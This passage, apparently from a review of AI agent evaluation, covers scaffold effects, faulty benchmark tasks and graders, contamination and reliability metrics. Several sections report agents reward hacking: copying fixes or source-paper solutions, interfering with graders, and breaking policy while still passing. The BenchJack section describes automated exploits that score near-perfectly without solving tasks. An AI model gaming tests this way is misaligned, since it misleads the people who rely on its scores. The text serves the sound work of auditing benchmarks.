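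*HarnessTax* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with seven models in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source scaffold pi. The study made three attempts at each of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 30 from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Changing the scaffold barely changed the success rate but changed the cost by up to a factor of five. Claude Fable 5 had a success rate of about 97% in all three scaffolds, according to *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (Fuentes Leone, 2026). A better scaffold could improve little on a rate that high, and a difference of several percentage points can easily go undetected in samples of 30 tasks.

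### When the scaffold changes success

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found a much larger effect from changing how a scaffold manages the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. The study compared two configurations of one scaffold. The control showed the model the whole conversation at every step and stopped the run when the window was full. Once the prompt filled half the window, the alternative cut long tool results down to their beginning and end, except for the four newest results, which it kept whole. It also warned a model that kept repeating a failing command, and corrected a few predictable mistakes in commands.

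With a context window of 20,480 tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 43 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks in the control and 72 in the alternative. The alternative alone solved 34 tasks and the control alone solved five, a split far too uneven to be chance even with one run per task. But the gain depended on the small window. At 43,008 tokens the alternative led by 87 to 76, and at 262,144 tokens the control led by 102 to 101. In the smallest window, the alternative also processed about twice as many prompt tokens as the control, because runs that would have stopped early continued.

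Lewis tested three more models in the small window without adjusting the settings for them. Devstral rose from 22 solved tasks to 53, Nemotron from 16 to 25, and Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54. All four models improved a great deal but stayed in the same order. Only Devstral's unusually large gain threatened that order, cutting Qwen3.8's lead over it from ten tasks to one. A scaffold can therefore change scores a lot without changing the ranking much, because the ranking changes only when some models gain more than others.

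*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) helps explain why some rankings change with the scaffold. In 176 settings with four models, ready-made tools helped models that were weak at writing shell commands, while models that were good at it did as well without the tools and cost less. A planning step made weaker models more accurate but mainly saved money with stronger ones. The study also confirmed that context management is most valuable when the context window is small, chiefly because it stops runs from overflowing the window.

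*How good is your harness?* (2026) found that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, choosing the best scaffold improved scores about as much as choosing the best model. The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that on long tasks, the choice of scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparable frontier models.

These claims can be true even though rankings were stable in the controlled tests, if they involve models with similar scores or scaffolds that differ greatly. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.6 is so large that no reasonable scaffold would reverse their order, but two frontier models a point apart could easily swap places. Some reported scaffold effects also come from poor connections to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that connects it to the benchmark)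 and 73.4% with a full one.

### Why cost varies more than success

An agent resends its instructions, tool descriptions and conversation history to the model at every step, so small differences between scaffolds add up over a long run. Liu and Han traced the cost differences to the length of the fixed instructions, the amount of history the scaffold keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. The most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another. The scaffold that sends the least text per step can still use the most tokens if the model takes more steps with it.

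Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task between scaffolds whose success rates differed by at most 8 points. Token counts don't determine cost on their own, because many providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored in a cache. On the flight-delay task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that one model cost about 23 times as much per run in Claude Code as in pi, mostly because caching worked with pi but hardly at all with Claude Code. Buyers therefore have to measure cost with the model, scaffold and provider they will use.

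### One standard scaffold or each model's best product

Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best agents can do. Customising the scaffold for each model tempts testers to keep adjusting it until the benchmark score rises.

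Testing every model in the same scaffold makes rankings more reliable, because the scaffold's overall quality cancels out of the comparison. If each model runs in a different product, differences in scaffold quality add to the error. In the example with equal variances, this lowers the ceiling on ranking reliability from 1/2 to 1/3. The loss may be smaller for real products, because developers choose designs that suit their models, but a reader still can't tell how much of the winner's lead comes from the model.

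A standard scaffold may suit some models better than others. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that developers reportedly train some models for particular scaffolds. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when they were moved to another. Testing such a model only in an unfamiliar scaffold would understate the performance its users get.

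However, a developer's own product is not always the best choice. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, compared such products with a neutral scaffold on private tasks and found no clear average advantage for either. With Claude Opus 4.8, the developer's product scored 9 points lower on 61 tasks in software repositories and 24 points higher on 19 programming-contest tasks. The contest result is imprecise (the interval runs from 3 to 45 points), but the opposite signs suggest that the mix of tasks can determine which scaffold scores higher. The neutral scaffold also cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task, so the developer's product could be better value even when it doesn't score higher.

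Products also change quickly. Liu and Han report that popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day, and that with a fixed model, 35 successive releases of one scaffold brought no significant improvement but nearly doubled its token use. A product's score therefore applies to one version, and its cost can go out of date even when its success rate does not.

The best test for someone choosing an agent to deploy is to run the few complete agents they are considering, in the versions they would use. For comparing models, one standard scaffold is a reasonable start when the gaps are large, but close rankings need at least a second scaffold. *Harbor-Index* offers a workable compromise by running each of its nine models both in a company's coding tool and in a shared scaffold called Terminus-2. If a model leads in both, its lead is less likely to come from the scaffold. If the order reverses,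 the tester can report which agent did better in each case but has no good basis for saying which model is better.

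## Faulty tasks, faulty graders and their repair

A task with the wrong answer key can make a comparison misleading, even one with many runs, matched environments and more than one scaffold.

### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two conditions for a trustworthy score. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means the grader passes a run if and only if the work is correct.

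τ-bench's airline tasks fail on task validity. In 38% of them (19 of 50), the customer asks for something the airline doesn't allow, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the one the agent started with. An agent that sends only empty replies changes nothing and passes. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent scores 38%, compared with about 35% for one built on GPT-4o. A reader who sees a score of 38% can't tell whether the agent did nothing or correctly refused 7 impossible requests and completed 12 of the other 31 tasks. A stricter grader could separate the two by checking whether the agent explained its refusal, and Zhu and colleagues' own checklist also counts the fault as a weakness in grading.

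*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a *τ²-Bench* task that fails on outcome validity. A customer wants to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of any others. The agent cancelled the right reservations and reported $708, the correct total for the remaining two ($402 and $306). The total in the answer key is $1,628 because its writer included reservations that the customer was cancelling. The final database was correct, but the grader failed the run because "1628" wasn't in the agent's reply. In a benchmark of 50 tasks, one such key lowers a flawless agent's score by two percentage points every time.

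Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. The table shows how much some of these faults could change a score.

| Benchmark | Fault | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | Agents can interfere with the tests | Up to 100 points too high |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | Up to 38 points too high |
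| KernelBench (code for GPUs) | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unchecked model as judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

Zhu and colleagues report relative errors of up to 100%. The do-nothing agent is one example, since it scored 38% without any of the ability being tested. Smaller errors also matter when agents have similar scores. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which wrong patches could pass the tests on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and they report that this made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

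### Two audits of τ-bench

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench by hand. In one airline task, the answer key requires the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer doesn't want to do, so an agent that follows the policy fails. Other tasks are ambiguous. In one, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the grader accepts only one.

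Cuadron and colleagues judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions too vague. They estimated that errors in the data limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks, which links to their paper, lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known faults in grading or description.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. The researchers looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially those where more capable agents did worse, and used the patterns they found to write instructions for two language models. The models read the logs and judged which runs deserved to pass, and the researchers then checked every task by hand. Nine tasks contradicted the airline's policy, eight had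 ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. Leaving these tasks out nearly doubled the agents' average pass^5. The researchers learned of the earlier audit only after finishing their own, so the similar totals are good evidence that about half the tasks were faulty.

Cuadron and colleagues also published a repaired version, τ-Bench Verified. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three benchmark runs.

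| Model | Airline, original | Airline, repaired | Retail, original | Retail, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

After the repair, GPT-5 went from last to first among the three models on the airline tasks. The original gaps were too small to rank the models, but the repair raised GPT-5's score by 34 points and Qwen's by 9, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. A model that follows the policy closely loses more points when the answer key breaks the policy, which may be why the faults lowered GPT-5's score so much. Some of the increase may also come from the longer instructions, which could have made the tasks easier as well as fairer.

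The faults also distorted the measured benefit of SABER, an add-on that reminds the agent of the rules and asks the user to confirm each change to the database. SABER raised GPT-5's airline score by 17.3 points on the original tasks but by only 3.1 on the repaired ones. The other two models gained more on the repaired tasks than on the original ones. A developer who tested only on the original tasks would have misjudged which model needed the add-on most.

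Princeton HAL removed the faulty tasks instead of repairing them and bases its main results on the remaining 26. This makes the scores more valid but less precise. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the 95% confidence interval from a single benchmark run widens from about ±14 to ±19 percentage points.

The maintainers of *τ²-Bench* released corrected tasks in March 2026 as τ³-bench, which also added banking tasks. But in November, *Veritas* (2026) reported 24 airline tasks on which the grader gave the same result for a correct run as for doing nothing. *Veritas* tested them alongside banking tasks, so the corrected release apparently still had this fault.

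### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to repair the original SWE-bench. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original problems, three engineers per problem, and kept the 500 that seemed sound. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, because many tests rejected correct solutions and models had seen some of the problems in training.

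OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the problem description never mentioned, and 5.1% had other faults.

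One problem asks for a program that draws diagrams of code to show the types programmers have declared. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Another problem comes from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

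Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, write that OpenAI found tests in this audit that wrong solutions could pass, but OpenAI reported finding tests that rejected correct ones. The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was well suited to finding overly strict tests but not lax ones. The research that Zhu and colleagues cite did find lax tests in SWE-bench Verified, so the benchmark has both faults.

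The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If an agent could not pass those problems honestly, its highest possible score would be about 84%, roughly three points above the best published score at the time, 80.9%. Progress had slowed to six points in six months.

Contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's problems or solutions in training, makes the strict tests more misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the Django framework, so the strict test measured memory instead of programming skill.

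To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the problems and their solutions and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns. A separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one problem and its solution when given only the problem's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another solution word for word. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination adds to a score.

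These faults matter most when comparing different models or treating a score as a measure of programming skill. They matter less when testing one model in several scaffolds, because the model remembers the same solutions in each. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed", but still publishes results for the 484 problems that run properly on its servers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, which put the number of broken tasks at 200. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks counted 249. The biggest disagreement was over tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers named as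 the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Unlike the earlier audit, this one examined successful attempts as well as failures.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 of those 80.3 points, so the best model must have earned at least 10 points on broken tasks. Lax tests, lucky guesses and contamination could all have helped it pass them, but the score doesn't show which did.

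Fault rates vary widely between benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used software to audit tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 77 of 225 tasks from Aider's multi-language programming benchmark, 137 of 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 5 of 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. It found no major faults in the 114 telecom tasks of *τ²-Bench*, which the developers wrote after problems with the airline and retail tasks became known.

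### BenchJack and reward hacking

An agent that gets a high score without doing the intended task is reward hacking. It might copy a published solution or interfere with the grader. Wang and colleagues cite the model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose reported score on SWE-bench was 81.4%. In about a quarter of its successes, it had copied the real fix from the project's history. Excluding those successes, its score would be about 61%.

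Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to find such weaknesses before agents exploit them. It directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks, search for eight known types of flaw, and write a working exploit. The flaws include poor separation between the agent being tested and the grader, answers the tested agent can access, and graders that rely on information it can alter. An exploit counts only if it runs through the benchmark's normal procedure and uses only information and actions available to a model under test.

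BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. Its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, without solving a single task. Most flaws affected either one task or a whole benchmark, and one benchmark-wide flaw can be enough for a near-perfect score. The results show that a determined attacker could cheat on these benchmarks, but not that the published scores came from cheating.

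A second coding agent then tried to repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack still succeeded on many tasks when it attacked again. The repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable because their design lets the agent influence the environment where grading happens, which a small patch can't fix.

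On the four benchmarks with sounder designs, Wang and colleagues repeated the attack and repair for up to three rounds. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits, and a stronger agent might find more. Claude Code powered both the attacker and the repairer, so both may have missed the same weaknesses.

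### Shortcuts and broken rules in recorded runs

Whether agents actually used a weakness is a question for their logs. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, say that a benchmark has protocol validity if an agent needs the intended ability to earn the score. Their audit asks whether the benchmark exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. When they have a fair score for comparison, they calculate the inflation as

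G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it.

A language model applied these questions to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, it found that 331 of 494 passing runs (67%) had earned misleading credit, mostly by finding the source paper and copying its solution. Runs whose answers closely matched the paper scored 0.850 on average and the others 0.403, so G is 0.447. The runs that found the paper may also have differed in other ways, so the shortcut might not explain the whole gap. In a check against 53 hand-labelled runs, the model was right in 29 of the 31 cases it flagged but missed 9 of the 38 actual cases, so the 67% may be an underestimate.

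Searching for a paper isn't cheating in itself, and many research assistants should do it. The score is misleading only if it is taken as evidence that the agent worked out the solution itself. Scores can also be inflated when the agent takes no shortcut. The grader in WildClawBench once gave full marks to an empty submission.

The rates for other benchmarks are harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues found misleading credit in 21.7% of the 106 SWE-bench Verified runs they examined, but they had already picked out those runs as suspicious, so this is not the rate for the whole benchmark. Five sets of runs had no cases, and four came from internal test suites at Tencent, where several of the researchers work. Keeping a benchmark private may well stop agents from looking up its answers, but it also means outsiders cannot check the result.

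An agent can also do the intended work but break rules along the way, for example by issuing a τ-bench return without the required confirmation. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often τ-bench gives credit to runs with such violations. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, and had GPT-5 check the logs for broken policies, false statements about policy, invented data, claims that didn't match the agent's actions, and customer requests or questions that the agent ignored.

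Cao and colleagues found at least one such violation in 27% to 78% of recorded successes. Counting only the successes without violations changed the models' ranking. The percentages depend on the judgments of GPT-5, which graded its own runs as well as those of competing models. It also relied on τ-bench's policy and answer keys, which contain faults. When Cao and colleagues read 131 of the flagged runs themselves, they found contradictory grading rules and successes caused by quirks of the simulated customer.

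In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) checked recorded passes for four conditions: whether the benchmark's grader gave the same verdict again, whether the log showed where the answer came from, whether the agent's final report was true, and whether the task's result stayed in the same score band over five runs. Only 19 of 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, met all four conditions, as did 42.2% of 180 passes on Terminal-Bench.

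The rejected passes were not necessarily undeserved. On Terminal-Bench, most of them failed the checks because the agent's results varied between runs. If an agent honestly solves a task in three of five attempts, its pass@1 of 60% is correct. Combining the four checks helps someone decide whether to rely on the agent, but it exaggerates how often the grader was wrong.

### How Terminal-Bench repairs its tasks

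In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 with automatic checks and a language model as judge, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Some instructions were too specific, some tests were incomplete, and some environments had changed because they relied on outside software. Version 2.1 contains the fixes.

Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the new ranking correlated at 0.958 with the old one, so an agent typically moved by one or two places. If every agent fails a broken task, repairing it raises the score of every agent that can solve it and leaves much of the order unchanged. In τ-bench, the faults affected some models much more than others. The order of three closely matched models also changes more easily than the order of 19 agents with a wide range of scores.

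The repairs also changed the agents' measured efficiency, raising it for some and lowering it for others. On the tasks that changed, 28.8% of the tokens counted as spent on failed runs in version 2.0 had gone into work that counts as solvable in version 2.1.

Time limits still affected scores in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Switching the same OpenAI model from the Codex scaffold to Terminus-2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points, and a larger budget for each task closed the gap. Version 4.0 eased such limits with resource settings based on Anthropic's method.

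Version 4.0 also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight had public solutions, two led models to refuse, and two had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility. The other two were saturated, which Terminal-Bench defines as every size of model in every current family solving the task in all five attempts. A saturated task can't distinguish between the best agents, though it could still show that a new model had become worse at something easy.

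Repaired tasks can still fail on another team's machines. *Veritas* ran the reference solutions for 66 tasks in version 4.0: 22 failed the tasks' tests, ten gave no result, and one environment failed to build. *Veritas* attributes these failures to its own setup and excluded the tasks. On the remaining 33, an agent that did nothing always failed, as it should.

### Version numbers and comparisons over time

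After every repair, readers need to know whether old scores still count. Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench has used a three-part version number to show this.

| Example of a new version | What changed | What testers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0.0 to 5.0.0 | The tasks, instructions, data, tools or resources that agents work with | Run the agents again |
| 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | Only the grading | Grade the saved runs again |
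| 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Documentation, reference solutions or the fixed versions of outside software | Keep the old scores |

Regrading is possible because agents don't see the grader, so changing it wouldn't have changed what they did. But it works only if testers saved everything the new grader needs. The current versioning rule doesn't apply to older version numbers. Version 2.1 corrected instructions and environments as well as tests, so under the current rule it would have been 3.0.

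Rerunning agents is expensive. On the version 4.0 leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion tokens and Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion. Every agent needs a similar run each time the first digit of the version number changes. Nobody can rerun a model that its company has withdrawn.

Scores from different versions of a benchmark can't show how much agents have improved unless the agents are rerun. Suppose a benchmark has 74 tasks and an agent solves 35 of them, including two saturated ones. If the maintainers remove the two saturated tasks and six that the agent fails, its score rises from 47.3% to 50% although the agent hasn't changed. If they remove only the saturated tasks, its score falls to 45.8%.

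Maintainers can relate scores on two versions of a benchmark by testing the same agents on both, as Buchanan and colleagues did with 19 agents on versions 2.0 and 2.1. Applying the same correction to every agent would still be inaccurate, because the repairs helped some more than others. A published score of 60% on version 2.0 might correspond to about 60% to 72% on version 2.1, so an older agent with that score could match a newer one that scores 70% on version 2.1.

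## Measuring reliability beyond the success rate

Even with sound tasks and a correct grader, a success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their attempts at 100 tasks. The first solves the same 80 tasks every time and fails the other 20, while the second has an 80% chance of solving any task. A company that gives the first agent the same kinds of jobs each week soon learns which ones to give to a person, and can let the agent do the rest without checking its work. With the second agent, someone has to check every job because any of them could fail.

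### How errors compound

A small error rate per step becomes a large one over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any single error ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that is 98% accurate per step would complete a 30-step task about 55% of the time. At 99% it would succeed 74% of the time, and to succeed 90% of the time it would need a per-step accuracy of 99.65%.

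Real runs seldom meet these conditions. An agent can undo a mistake by reading the error message and trying again. If the 98% agent repairs half of its mistakes in time, it finishes 74% of its tasks instead of 55%. An unnoticed mistake can also lead to others, as happened with the wrongly registered customer in SaaS-Bench.

An agent's error rate per step also depends on how hard the task is. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 96% of the steps right on the other half. It averages 98% per step, but it finishes 65% of its 30-step tasks, compared with 55% if every step had a 98% chance of success. It finishes more tasks because more of its errors occur in runs that have already failed.

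Errors that occur together do more damage when one agent has to catch another's mistakes. If two agents each miss a fault 20% of the time, both will miss it 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they always err together. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying the reliabilities of the parts gives the wrong reliability for the system. It also describes a case in which no single part seems to have failed: a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The 55% figure is a fair warning about long tasks, but measuring how often an agent finishes them requires testing whole runs.

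### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. Engineers there define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. This definition is hard to apply to agents because nobody has agreed on the range of requests an agent will meet or on what counts as a failure, including whether an agent fails if it reaches a correct result unsafely. The twelve metrics instead cover behaviour that testers can already observe.

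Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard. The dashboard combines results from two benchmarks.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
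| | Action types | Whether runs use the same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of the success rate kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Share kept when data formats and tool names change | 0.82–1.00 |
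| | Prompt | Share kept when the instruction has different wording | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | How close confidence is to the actual outcome | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule | 0.67–0.99 |
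| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

To measure outcome consistency, testers run each task several times and record the share of successes, p̂. The score for the task is

(2p̂ − 1)²

and the benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. A task that the agent solves half the time scores 0, a success rate of 0.8 scores 0.36, and a success rate of 1.0 scores 1. Of the two agents at the start of this section, the first therefore scores 1 and the second 0.36. A task that the agent always fails also scores 1, because the result never varies, so the metric means little without the success rate beside it.

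The preprint used a faulty version of this formula. It gave 0 to every task with both successes and failures, so four successes in five scored the same as two in five. Readers spotted the mistake, and the June 2026 version corrects it. The corrected score still overstates the consistency of unsteady agents when there are few runs, because some runs agree by luck. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.20 on average instead of 0, and one with an 80% chance would score 0.49 instead of 0.36. Princeton University deliberately chose a score that describes the observed runs rather than one that estimates how consistent later runs would be. Adjusted to estimate later runs, the lowest score on the tracker, 0.55, would be about 0.44.

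For calibration, testers sort the results into groups by the agent's stated confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

where n_b is the number of results in group b, N is the total, ȳ_b is the group's success rate and c̄_b is its average confidence. The metric is 1 minus this error. If an agent claims 90% confidence on 60 tasks and solves 45 of them, and claims 50% on another 40 and solves 20, the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

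An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still give no useful warning of failure. If it solves 70% of its tasks and claims 70% confidence on every one, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence ratings don't help predict which tasks it will fail. Discrimination measures how well the ratings separate successes from failures, as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5.

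The safety score combines the two safety metrics. If V is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule, and H is the average severity of the worst violation in those tasks (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high), then

safety = 1 − V × H

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, measuring predictability with the Brier score. They leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that does severe harm in 1% of its tasks has a safety score of 0.99, and including that score would raise its overall average. Instead, they treat any drop in safety as a separate constraint. But the safety score is also an average, so an agent that commits only minor violations in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99 too. Anyone choosing between these two agents needs to see compliance and harm severity separately.

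### How the tests worked

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on GAIA's 165 questions, which require web browsing and work with files, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known faults. They used one scaffold for each benchmark and ran every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

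GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, the test program either simulated tool failures such as timeouts or changed formats, such as "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the logs for broken rules and rated their severity.

The June version also fixed the GAIA scaffold, which had let agents open a file that contained the answer, see the benchmark's name in file paths, and visit websites that republish the questions with their answers. An agent that looks up the answer every time can appear both accurate and consistent.

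In late November 2026, the tracker still listed the same 15 agents. The newest used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the tracker had no results for the strongest models of the autumn. The data company Toloka has tested some newer models on business tasks. In Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, a task counts as solved only if all five runs succeed. Fable 5 solved 57.8% of tasks by this rule, Opus 4.8 solved 50.1%, and the GPT-5.5 family solved 46% to 48%. An agent can raise this kind of score by becoming more consistent or more capable, so Fable 5's lead could come from either.

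### Small gains in two years

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while success rates rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The contrast between success rates and reliability depends partly on the scales. On the tracker, success rates range from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But a third of the reliability score is robustness, which has little room to rise because every agent already scores at least 0.84 on it. It is fairer to compare how far agents fall short of a perfect score. By that measure, reliability still lags, but by less than in the raw scores. From the least to the most reliable agent, the failure rate drops by a factor of 3.3 (from 83% to 25%) and the shortfall in reliability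 by a factor of 2.4 (from 0.31 to 0.13).

Some of the gain in reliability also reflects higher accuracy. The Brier score depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that reports complete certainty on every task gets a Brier score equal to its success rate. The three most accurate agents on the tracker succeed 79% to 80% of the time and have Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81. By this measure, their confidence ratings were hardly more informative than if they had reported complete certainty every time.

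Agents often failed tasks that they had solved in another run. They chose similar kinds of action each time but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The consistency formula may also contribute, since it also gives high scores to agents that consistently fail. The least accurate agent on the tracker, with a success rate of 17%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten other agents.

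Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was even underconfident, but on τ-bench most models remained severely overconfident. Discrimination, the ability to foresee particular failures, improved less evenly. It generally rose on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated and in some recent models got worse. Rabanser and colleagues also tested whether a user could raise the success rate by keeping only the results with the highest confidence. For most models on τ-bench, this worked no better than keeping results at random, but it helped modestly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

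Most agents handled tool failures and changed formats well, but rewording the instructions lowered several models' success rates, mainly on GAIA. An agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may start a different web search and never recover, whereas τ-bench allows only a few valid actions.

The good results on tool failures are weaker evidence than they seem. The test program was set to disrupt 20% of calls, but in the paper's pseudocode it retries each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one disruption in ten persists after all three retries, so the agent would receive an error in about 2% of its calls.

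Recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues write that most violations were of low to moderate severity, but for nine of the 15 agents on the tracker, the average severity is above the value for a medium violation. A few severe violations among many minor ones could produce such an average. A language model made these judgments, and the researchers leave human validation to future work.

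### How faulty answer keys make agents look overconfident

If an agent solves a task with high confidence but the answer key is wrong, the metrics record a confident failure. Suppose an agent solves 90% of its tasks and claims 90% confidence on each, so its calibration error is zero. If the answer keys reject a fifth of its correct solutions, its measured success rate falls to 72% and its calibration error rises to 0.18, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

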